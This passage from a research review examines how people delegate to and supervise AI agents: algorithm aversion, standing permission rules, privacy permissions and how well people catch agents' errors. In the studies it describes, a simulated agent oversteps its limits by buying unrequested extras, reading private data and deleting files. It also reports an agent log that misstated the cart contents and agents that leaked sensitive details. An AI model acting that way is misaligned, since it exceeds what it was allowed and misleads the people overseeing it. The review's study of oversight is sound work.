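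The scoring also counts trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, even though the credit card plan worked 78% of the time. "Risk" in the questionnaire could mean a likely error, a serious one or both, so the answers don't show which part of expected loss people had in mind.

The experiment cannot show whether people choose more control when the risk is higher, because the researchers assigned the level of control. Editing the plan raised the success rate on the currency trades from zero to between 10% and 13%, but people also made good plans worse. The average quality of the alarm plan fell from a perfect 5.0 to 4.3 among those who edited the plan and then left execution to the agent. Participants earned an extra £0.05 for each good plan and each correct result, whether the task was repaying $12,000 or setting an alarm, so the stakes differed only in the task descriptions. The agent used GPT-3.5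 Turbo, which is far weaker than the models in current agents, so its success rates are a poor guide to how agents perform today.

### Choosing the worse expert when more is at stake

Before language-model agents, researchers studied the simpler choice between relying on an algorithm and relying on a person. Their experiments are useful here because the researchers stated the odds. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 German students to choose between an algorithm that succeeded 70% of the time and a human expert who succeeded 60% of the time. A success paid €4, so choosing the algorithm was worth €2.80 on average and choosing the human €2.40. Each student saw one of six scenarios.

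In the three high-stakes scenarios (driving, reading medical scans and assessing criminal case files), 49.3% of participants chose the human over the algorithm, compared with 29.2% in the three low-stakes ones (dating, recipes and weather forecasts). Expected loss does not justify this shift, since the algorithm failed less often and higher stakes therefore strengthened the case for choosing it.

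The scenarios differed in more than gravity. People may have doubted that a 70% success rate was realistic for a self-driving car, or felt that humans should make decisions about criminal cases. Students rated the gravity of recipe selection at 7.87 out of 10, much closer to criminal files (8.68) than to weather forecasts (5.52), so the division into grave and trivial scenarios was rough.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers removed this problem. In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) gave 150 students a single scenario in which a company had to follow either a management consultant or a computer program. The success rates were again 60% and 70%. For half of the students, the decision barely affected the company's profits. For the other half, a failure threatened the company's existence. The consultant was chosen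 by 17.3% of the low-stakes group and 30.7% of the high-stakes group, a difference that just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

The paper emphasizes the 99 business students, among whom the share not choosing the program rose from 11.5% to 36.2% when the stakes were higher. Subtracting them from the totals shows that the share fell from 30.4% to 21.4% among the other 51 students. With so few people, that fall may be due to chance, but it makes the overall effect look less secure. Students also earned the same €1 for a success in both versions, so only the imaginary company had more to lose. Even when the company's survival was at stake, 69% of students chose the program, which had the better stated odds.

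### Misjudging one's own error rate

People deciding whether to delegate to an agent usually have to estimate their own error rate, which is harder than comparing two known success rates, and an experiment from 2018 suggests that they do this badly. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) paid online workers 5 cents for each of 100 images they classified correctly. Some of the workers could hand any image to an AI that they knew was 77% accurate overall. Every mistake cost the same 5 cents, so these workers only needed to delegate whenever they thought their own chance of being right was below 77%.

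| Who did the work | Images correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| The AI alone | 77.0% |
| The AI, delegating to people when its confidence was low | 87.0% |

People who could delegate did not do significantly better than people working alone, and they did worse than if they had delegated every image. On easier images, they delegated more as difficulty increased, from about 2% of images that everyone could classify to 18% of those that 70% could, according to the fitted line. On harder images, delegation stayed at 17% to 19% regardless of difficulty. Going by the AI's overall accuracy, a worker with a 40% chance of classifying an image correctly would earn 2 cents on average by keeping it and 3.85 cents by delegating it.

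Fügener and colleagues rule out a general dislike of the AI as the explanation. In a second experiment with 453 people, they told one group to delegate unless they were fully certain. This group delegated much more, but its accuracy rose by only 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that people lacked "metaknowledge", or knowledge of what they did and didn't know. The lack was only partial, since workers' accuracy on the images they kept rose from 43% at the lowest of four levels of certainty to 87% at the highest. But at the second-highest level they were right only 68% of the time and would have done better to delegate those images too.

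In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked people how likely the AI was to be correct in grammar, travel and image-question tasks. Those who thought it more accurate were substantially more likely to delegate, so choices also respond to the perceived chance of error. But on average, people revised their estimates only about half as much as required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. If the evidence warranted raising an estimate from 60% to 80%, a typical person would have reached about 70%. Someone who updates this slowly would keep refusing to delegate to an agent after it had become reliable, or keep trusting one after it had become worse.

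### Raising the money at stake

A full test of expected loss would vary both the error rate and the size of the loss in the same experiment. Fügener and colleagues kept the loss fixed, and the two experiments with human experts and algorithms kept the error rates fixed. Recent studies with bonuses come closer to a full test, but their results disagree.

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose a fictional disease in computer-generated creatures, with advice from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group expected a bonus of up to £1.50 and read that the disease was mild. The other expected up to £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening. The second group took longer over each diagnosis with the AI's advice, as they should if errors have worse consequences, but they also accepted more of its wrong answers. Johnson suggests that pressure may lead people who can't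 verify their own judgement to defer to the machine. The higher bonus also required 90% accuracy instead of 75%, so the second group faced a harder target as well as a larger loss.

Bonuses had the opposite effect in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025). Without them, people's reliance on AI advice averaged 0.51 on a scale where higher numbers mean more reliance. When some items carried a bonus, reliance was 0.10 on those items and 0.45 on the rest. People also relied less on the AI where it was more accurate than they were, and so gave up correct answers. The researchers designed the bonuses to encourage independent thinking, so the drop is not purely a response to higher stakes. The result still shows that people can treat items very differently within one session when the payoffs visibly differ.

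People can also limit a possible loss by declining to answer a question, but money had little effect on how often they did so in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). Without access to an AI, people withheld an answer 17% of the time when no money was at stake and 21% of the time when money was at stake, a difference that could be due to chance. When they could ask an AI, people almost never withheld an answer, with or without money at stake.

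If two methods take equal effort, raising the stakes should not change which one people pick, because it multiplies both expected losses by the same factor. It should only make people willing to spend more time checking. The extra time people took in Johnson's experiment fits this prediction. However, higher stakes also made them follow the AI's mistakes more often, and made people in the earlier studies rely more on the less accurate human, which the prediction does not explain.

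People can also earn less by keeping control. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained over coloured chips in groups of three and kept whatever surplus they earned. Each person played one game with an AI that recommended moves (the adviser), one with an AI that commented on the player's own moves, and one with an AI that could act for the player (the delegate). All three used the same model, which was better at the game than people. When asked which they preferred, 44% chose the adviser and 19% the delegate, although groups earned significantly more only when they had access to the delegate. Players with an adviser often changed or ignored its proposals and went back to the less profitable trades that people usually make.

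The formula for expected cost assumes that a check removes errors without adding any. In this game, as with the alarm plans, people who intervened also replaced good decisions with worse ones. Still, individual players weren't clearly wrong to prefer the adviser. Zhu and colleagues describe the individual gains from delegating as only suggestive, and much of the benefit went to others. Players who didn't use the AI earned 21.6% more when others in their group did. Players who considered only their own winnings therefore had less reason to delegate than the group's total would suggest.

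## Experiments on whether people keep to their own rules

The limits people state in advance only loosely predict what they approve when an agent asks. The most direct evidence is an August 2026 experiment by Yan, which let people write standing rules and then recorded what they approved. Most avoided writing firm rules, and about half approved at least one kind of action they had earlier said an agent should never take.

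### A simulated day with an agent

The 113 participants were US adults who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a scripted day in which it sorted their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for these tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass without being asked.

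One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions, let eight through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. People in the third group first set their own "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Five routine actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

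| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people with their own rules blocked the least overreach. The adjusted gap between them and those who approved every action was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between them and the automated review group was not statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups felt similarly in control.

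The rules blocked so little because most of them put off the decision until the agent asked for approval. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. The agent attempted 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules turned the other 199 into approval prompts. People approved 133 of those 199, or 66.8%. They took about nine seconds per prompt, a figure that also covers prompts for necessary actions.

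The next table shows how often people approved each overreach action when a prompt appeared. For the group with rules, it includes only people whose rule was "ask".

| Overreach action | Approved every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
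| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

None of the day's tasks required the agent to read private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have blocked any necessary actions. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". But they could not have known that no task would need this information when they wrote the rule, and someone who might later want help with a budget has a reason not to forbid access. For the other three categories, a single rule had to cover both necessary actions and overreach. "Never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions, which narrower rules, such as a spending limit, might have avoided.

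### From "never" to "approve"

Before the day began, participants answered eight questions, two per category, about what an agent should do in particular situations. The outcomes matched these preferences about 75% of the time among people who approved every action and 74% under automated review. Writing rules did not improve the match.

In the group with rules, 56 of the prompts for overreach concerned something to which the person had earlier answered "never", the firmest preference. People approved 24 of these prompts (43%), and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one.

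Some people had already softened their position when they wrote their rules. In 22 cases, a person answered both questions about a category with "never" or both with "allow", but the person wrote the matching rule in only 11 of them. The 43% therefore comes from people who had replaced "never" with "ask" and were probably the least committed to "never". Those who kept "never" as a rule had no chance to approve the actions it covered, so the experiment can't show whether they would have approved them too.

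Some people who answered "never" and later approved the action may not have broken their own rule. The questions asked whether the agent should, for example, read private messages "on its own". The page defined "never" as blocking the action altogether, but some people may have meant only that the agent should never do it without asking.

### How much the experiment can show

The approval rate of 66.8% leaves out people who had chosen "never", which makes the group with rules look more permissive than it was. But this can't explain the whole difference, because people with rules still approved 54% of all overreach if every action that "never" rules blocked counts as a refusal and nothing that "allow" rules let through counts as an approval. People who saw a prompt for every action approved 40%. For bank transactions, the same calculation gives 43% against 35%, so most of the gap in the table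 for that action comes from who saw the prompt. For the lounge pass, the gap is still 54% against 32%.

Assignment to groups was not fully random. Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited people only for the group with rules, which had ended up small. Among the 94 people from the first round, those with rules blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, so the later recruits did not create the result. However, only 16 of those 94 were in the group with rules, against 34 and 44 in the others, a split that equal chances of assignment would rarely produce. More people may have abandoned the version that made them write rules, and those who finished it may have been unusually patient or agreeable.

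The experiment also does not explain why people approved more after writing rules. Perhaps they felt that the rules already protected them and treated the remaining prompts as a formality.

### Whether the approvals were mistakes

People who approved overreach weren't necessarily worse off. The travel insurance cost at most $12, and the prompt stated the price. If there was a 30% chance that the person would later consider the $12 wasted, the expected loss was $3.60, which some travellers would accept in exchange for the cover.

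A prompt also gives the person information they lacked when they set the limit. Someone who says "never buy extras" is guarding against every purchase an agent might think of, including expensive and useless ones. Once the agent proposes insurance for $12, most of the uncertainty about what it might buy is gone. The same person can reasonably want a firm limit on unsupervised spending and still approve the insurance.

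This defence works less well for private information, because the loss from letting an agent read bank transactions depends on what happens to the data afterwards. It also doesn't explain why approvals varied so little between very different actions. Among people who saw every prompt, 12 of 34 approved each of four actions: buying the insurance, permanently deleting the timesheet, reading the bank transactions and reading the private messages. Still, in all three groups, people were most willing to approve the phone call, which could do little harm, and least willing to approve the public post, which could tell a burglar that the house was empty. But the agent had no access to real accounts, so nobody stood to lose anything, and nobody was asked how bad each outcome would be.

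Even a "never" rule protects people only as well as the software that applies it. In a separate technical test, Yan used an AI model to categorize agents' tools based on their descriptions. Simulated "never" rules that relied on the model's labels missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

### Paying to decide later

Choosing "ask" can be sensible when people don't know what an agent will try to do. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, tested a similar preference for keeping a decision open. He offered 357 people a Starbucks voucher worth $7 if a promotional website could publish their name and favourite drink, or $5 if it could not. They could choose at once or wait a week for more details about the website.

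When waiting reduced the value of the vouchers by $1, 14.4% of people still waited. In another group, where choosing at once cost $1, 10% paid to lock in the private voucher. Cofone concludes that uncertainty about the risk affects privacy choices more than temptation does, since people who fear temptation should want to commit early. But the two percentages represent 17 and 12 people, too few to show that the groups differ.

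His stronger evidence is that 60.8% waited when choosing at once cost $1, compared with 21.8% when both options were free. But in the first case waiting also left people with $1 more, so many of those who waited may just have wanted the larger voucher. Another 29% gave up $1 to take the non-private voucher immediately, which suggests that some people will pay to be done with a decision.

### Permissions for personal data

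In a larger study of agents, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about many kinds of data instead of four broad categories. They had 203 US adults train an imaginary personal assistant. For each of 20 requests, such as booking a flight, participants decided which pieces of information the assistant could share with its tools. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" or "never".

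Here too, many answers, about 55%, settled only the current request and left later ones undecided. How often people gave permanent permission depended strongly on the area of life.

| Area | Always share | Never share |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% |
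| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |

Finance's rank matches the caution people express in surveys, but health ranks above shopping. Even for hospital bookings, people gave permanent permission 54% of the time.

Choices also varied within each area. For travel requests, people chose "always" for 43.9% of calendar data but only 17.8% of cloud storage data, which included documents such as passport scans. A blanket yes or no would have matched every choice made by about 85% of participants in entertainment and smart home, but by fewer than half in finance, travel or shopping. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise said that permission decisions depend on the scope, the risk and the task.

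Five of the 20 requests included data that the task did not need. These requests are a useful test of expected loss because sharing unneeded data brings no benefit, and even a small risk should be reason enough to refuse. Wu and colleagues also asked participants which data they thought the assistant needed. Participants shared the unneeded data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and still shared it about 38% of the time when they recognized that it was not.

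The first figure reflects a mistake about the benefit, which people can make while still weighing risks sensibly. The behavior behind the second is harder to defend, although some of the data was nearly harmless. For example, people shared the name of a work chat group in 88.9% of the cases where the task didn't need it. They were much more careful with sensitive data, and withheld Social Security numbers 46.3% of the time even when the task required them. Requests that included unneeded data also made people firmer. On those requests, 78.8% of people used "never" at least once, compared with 68.0% on the others, even though there were three times as many of the others.

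### Predicting permissions from attitudes

If stated concerns guided these choices, people who worry about an area should give fewer permanent permissions in it. This held for travel, where people who named it as a privacy concern chose "always" for 20.3% of the data, compared with 36.0% among all participants. But people who named finance as a concern chose "always" about as often as participants overall (22.4% versus 22.2%) and "never" slightly less often (13.9% versus 16.9%).

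Wu and colleagues also built a program to predict each person's permissions. It combined a language model, which was given the person's background, attitudes and past decisions, with collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of similar users. The program predicted 85.1% of all decisions correctly, and 94.4% of those in the quarter of cases where its confidence was highest.

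Without any past decisions, the program had to rely on demographics, experience with AI and stated attitudes to privacy. Its accuracy fell to 66.9%, slightly below the 69% it would have achieved by always guessing "share". A record of one to four past requests raised accuracy to 77.7%. People's past decisions were therefore much more informative than their stated general attitudes to privacy.

The test left out every answer that included "ask next time", so it covered only cases in which people had made up their minds. It also shows that a program can predict people's choices without protecting them, since one that learns from someone who overshares will overshare on their behalf. Even at its most accurate, the full version would have shared 15.2% of the data that people had said it should never share.

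*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) found a similar weakness across five studies of chatbots and agents, including this one. It tested how well language models could predict the answers of 1,000 real users, and the best model matched 40.4% of the answers. Information about users' privacy attitudes and experience with AI improved accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points on average, and attitudes alone often helped less than experience alone. However, the poor predictions may partly reflect the models' limits, and most questions required an exact match on a four- or five-point scale.

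### The privacy paradox

Long before AI agents existed, researchers noticed that people who say they value privacy give away personal data for very little, which they have called the "privacy paradox" since 2007. Solove (2021) reviews the main studies in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*. In a German experiment from 2012, people bought a DVD from one of two online shops. One was a euro cheaper but asked for the buyer's monthly income and full date of birth, while the other asked for a favourite colour and year of birth. Nearly all participants chose the cheaper shop, although 95% said they were interested in protecting their personal information. In a 2005 survey, 87.5% of people who were strongly concerned about the collection of details such as their name and address had signed up for a loyalty card with their real details.

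Some commentators conclude that people don't really value privacy, and others that biases and manipulative design distort their behaviour. Solove argues that general attitudes and particular choices don't contradict each other, because they concern different things. A person can think privacy very important and still judge that a DVD shop, bound by strict European data law, is unlikely to misuse information about their income. In terms of expected loss, the general attitude mainly reflects how bad misuse could be, while the choice also depends on how likely this shop is to misuse the information.

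Solove's reply fits the study of data permissions well, since people shared some financial data and withheld the rest. It fits the experiment on standing rules less well, because the earlier questions described almost the same actions as the later prompts. One question was about an agent that reads private messages on its own initiative, which the agent later tried to do. Solove also warns against generalising between nearly identical situations at different times, because a person's view of the risk may have changed. But if every new moment counts as a new context, no approval could ever conflict with an earlier rule. A more useful test is whether the person learned something relevant in between, such as the price of the insurance. A prompt that merely repeats the earlier question would not count.

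Solove argues that nobody can learn enough about how organisations will combine and use their data to judge the risks properly, and he doesn't claim that people choose well. His reply answers the charge that people are inconsistent, but it doesn't show that their choices track expected loss. Martin (2020), in *Breaking the Privacy Paradox*, found that consumers still have strong expectations of privacy after they disclose information, so sharing data doesn't mean that they have stopped caring about it.

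The reply also depends on people assessing the risk in the case before them, but with agents they may not notice it. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 people to write a message, such as a reply to their mother's question about work, and then showed them an agent's version that revealed sensitive information. Nearly half (48.0%) preferred the agent's message or thought both were good. Participants later rated the harm of each disclosure. By those ratings, harmful disclosures would have risen from 15.7% in the messages participants wrote to 38.4% if those who preferred the agent's message had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both had also sent the agent's.

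These figures don't show how often agents leak information, because Zhang and colleagues chose messages that leaked it, written by models that are now old. The private details were also invented, so participants had less reason to guard them. But the survey did not mention privacy until participants had chosen, and most said they chose for other qualities, such as a personal tone or catchy wording.

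## Experiments on how well people check an agent's work

A person who sets an agent to "ask", or who plans to look over its work before using it, is counting on catching most of its errors in time, which means a high d in the formula p(1 − d)S. If they expect to catch 90% of errors but catch only 40%, six times as many errors get through, and their expected loss is six times what they thought they had accepted. Their settings may still have been sensible given what they believed.

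### Why people check less

Several things can lower d once an agent has taken over a task, and not all of them are mistakes. Automation bias can make people miss on-screen evidence against the agent's answer. Complacency is a drop in monitoring, often after a run of good results. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on both and explained them by how people divide their attention. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task. This is the normal situation with an agent, because people usually hand over a task to do something else.

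According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions of complacency require that people monitor less than they should and that failures result, so checking a reliable agent less often isn't complacent in itself. Checking less after a run of successes is a mistake when the run is too short to show that the agent is reliable. An agent that fails one task in five still has about an 11% chance of getting ten in a row right.

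Approval fatigue can set in even if a person's opinion of the agent hasn't changed. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they clicked through prompts they recognised and sometimes didn't review at all when deadlines were tight. Their approval logs would look the same as those of people who had come to trust the agent.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to separate fatigue from trust using the records of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code for open-source projects. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the share they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general.

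Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more of an agent's code but inspect it just as closely. However, justified trust is also a good reason to inspect code less closely, and better code gives reviewers less to comment on. The researchers acknowledge that the agents may have improved during the seven months they studied.

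People also save effort on purpose. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often rely on flawed automation to save mental effort for other tasks, although an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time can leave them worse off than no aid. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about when they stop checking its output. One would not use the output directly for a "high-priority or high-value" task but accepted it more readily when little was at stake. This is consistent with minimizing expected loss, provided the person is right about the stakes and the error rate. Another said that when very busy they "might not even realize" that they had stopped evaluating the output, in which case they had not stopped because they judged the expected loss to be low.

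### Code that passed the checks

After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and MIT ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two and failed visibly in two. Participants could submit a function only after it passed automated checks. Code with a silent defect passed from the start, while the visibly failing code did not and had a comment pointing out the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

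In one task, the agent had to add up members' charges, and the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the defect, but running the code on a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The table shows how far they got in each attempt.

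| Furthest point reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that exposed the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 attempts, people did more than the required checks. Most failures came from testing the wrong thing or misreading the result, so the amount of checking predicts d poorly.

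Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that their final code met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts (79%) in which they left a silent defect unfixed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People seem to have had some idea of how thoroughly they had checked, but much less idea of whether they had missed a defect.

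More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. In He and colleagues' simulation with payments and bookings, people with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent's results were correct.

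Some participants may have missed defects because they reasonably chose to save time. One said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem to need as much effort. But someone who knowingly skips a check should be less sure of the result, unless they have good reason to trust the agent. The high confidence ratings therefore suggest that many participants misjudged the situation.

The 39% is not a general estimate of d. The share that people fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, and the researchers had planted all the defects in short, artificial tasks. In longer projects with real consequences, people might check more carefully, but they would also have much more code to check.

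### Agents that browse and buy

People who watch an agent use a website can stop it before it commits them to anything. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of supervision on sites with "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users, such as pre-ticked boxes. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on another eight. They watched recorded videos of the agent and could skip a task if they disagreed with what it was doing.

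According to the published percentages, supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. The paper's text reports 14 improvements. With harmful default settings, the avoidance rate was 80% for supervisors and 33% for people working alone. Some of the improvement may come from Operator, which had been the best of six agents at avoiding dark patterns in an earlier test.

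Participants avoided more manipulations when supervising an agent than when working alone, but they did not notice more of them. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. Supervisors often avoided a manipulation by abandoning the task when the agent did something unexpected, and they lost nothing by doing so because nobody needed the purchase. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones". But supervisors almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, such as before placing an order.

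In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lets the user edit its plan or take over the browser. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the participant and agent together got the result wrong in one of nine attempts to add a pizza to a cart, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart when there were two, and the participant believed the log. The study did not include people running one task at a time, so it can't show how much dividing their attention contributed to the errors.

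In He and colleagues' simulation, requiring people to approve each step did not make them better at judging the outcome. Among people who could not edit the plan, 66% correctly judged whether the result was right when the agent ran by itself, compared with 65% when they approved or corrected each action. Approving each step did help with planning a trip to Japan, where the success rate rose from 6% to 23% because people could replace an itinerary that didn't fit the request.

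### Doctors given wrong advice

The best recent evidence in medicine comes from a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

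| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about twice the average drop. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the averages also include physicians who didn't look at the advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice was worse than none.

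Accuracy can drop even more when wrong advice follows a run of correct advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so skill reduced the effect but didn't remove it, much as with the programmers.

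Other medical studies found much smaller losses of accuracy. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 readings a pathologist became less accurate by adopting its mistake. Those 12 are 0.2% of all readings but equal to a tenth of the AI's errors. The AI's mistakes did little damage to accuracy overall, largely because they were rare. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, the AI was wrong in 30% of the cases after the first ten.

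In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether a measurement from a tissue sample was above a 25% threshold, first on their own and then after seeing an AI's advice. They switched from a correct judgement to the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) and corrected their own mistake in 29. Time pressure did not change how often they adopted a wrong answer, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

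### What people believe about their own checking

To judge whether someone was sensible to rely on their own checking, a researcher would have to ask what share of errors the person expected to catch and then measure the share they caught. In these experiments, no researcher directly asked participants for that estimate.

Confidence in the finished work is not a good substitute, because it depends on beliefs about both the agent's error rate (p) and the share of errors people catch (d). A programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment could have been confident because they thought the agent rarely made mistakes, without overestimating their own checking. In fact, about half of the code that passed the checks from the start was defective. People who underestimate p need information about the agent, while those who overestimate d need to know how many errors they miss.

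Someone who says they would let an agent spend money only with their approval may be weighing the stakes properly but overestimating how much their approval reduces the risk.

### What restores attention

An obvious failure may make people check more carefully, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The 9% comes from six people, and the difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), although it remained after adjusting for task difficulty.

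A temporary boost in attention would not explain the whole pattern. People fixed about 39% of the silent defects they met before the visible failure in the same round. If the boost had only worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Perhaps a success soon after a failure is especially reassuring, but the six people may also have been weaker programmers. Overall, people were about as likely to fix a silent defect after a visible failure as before one.

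Showing participants how their solutions had performed was more promising. They saw these results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They made extra checks about as often as before (in 92% and 91% of attempts), but they recognised more of the defects. The session ended after three more tasks, so the experiment did not test whether the improvement would last.

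Practice may also explain part of the improvement, because every participant saw their results. One participant said the feedback suggested "there might be a trap in the questions", a suspicion that may not carry over to ordinary work. Feedback doesn't always correct people's beliefs. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people received immediate feedback while using an automated aid, but their trust in the aid did not follow changes in its reliability.

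Giving people more information can help them reject unsafe requests, but it slows them down. In an experiment with 80 people in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), participants approved 55% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 24% with a fuller one, which took about twice as long.

Explanations have helped less. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions on another 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in medicine, Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI recommendations. Training alone is not enough either. The physicians in Pakistan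 still followed wrong advice after their course, although the trial had no untrained group to show whether the course had helped.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose several other measures, including regular breaks, rotating people between tasks, and having people record their own view before they see the agent's. They call for researchers to test these ideas with agents. The medical experts rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one, but they all gave their own estimates first, so the study can't show whether doing that helped.

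Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person checking it catches them. The share caught would give that person an estimate of their own d, as long as the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the agent's real ones. People might also check more carefully because they expect planted errors, and then the estimate would hold only while the planting continued.

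## Coding agents: usage logs and developers' own accounts

Programmers who use coding agents can lose much more from an agent's mistakes than most participants in the experiments, who had little at stake. The agents edit programmers' real files, run commands on their computers and sometimes change systems that customers depend on. The products also keep detailed usage logs, so researchers know more about delegation in programming than in any other kind of work.

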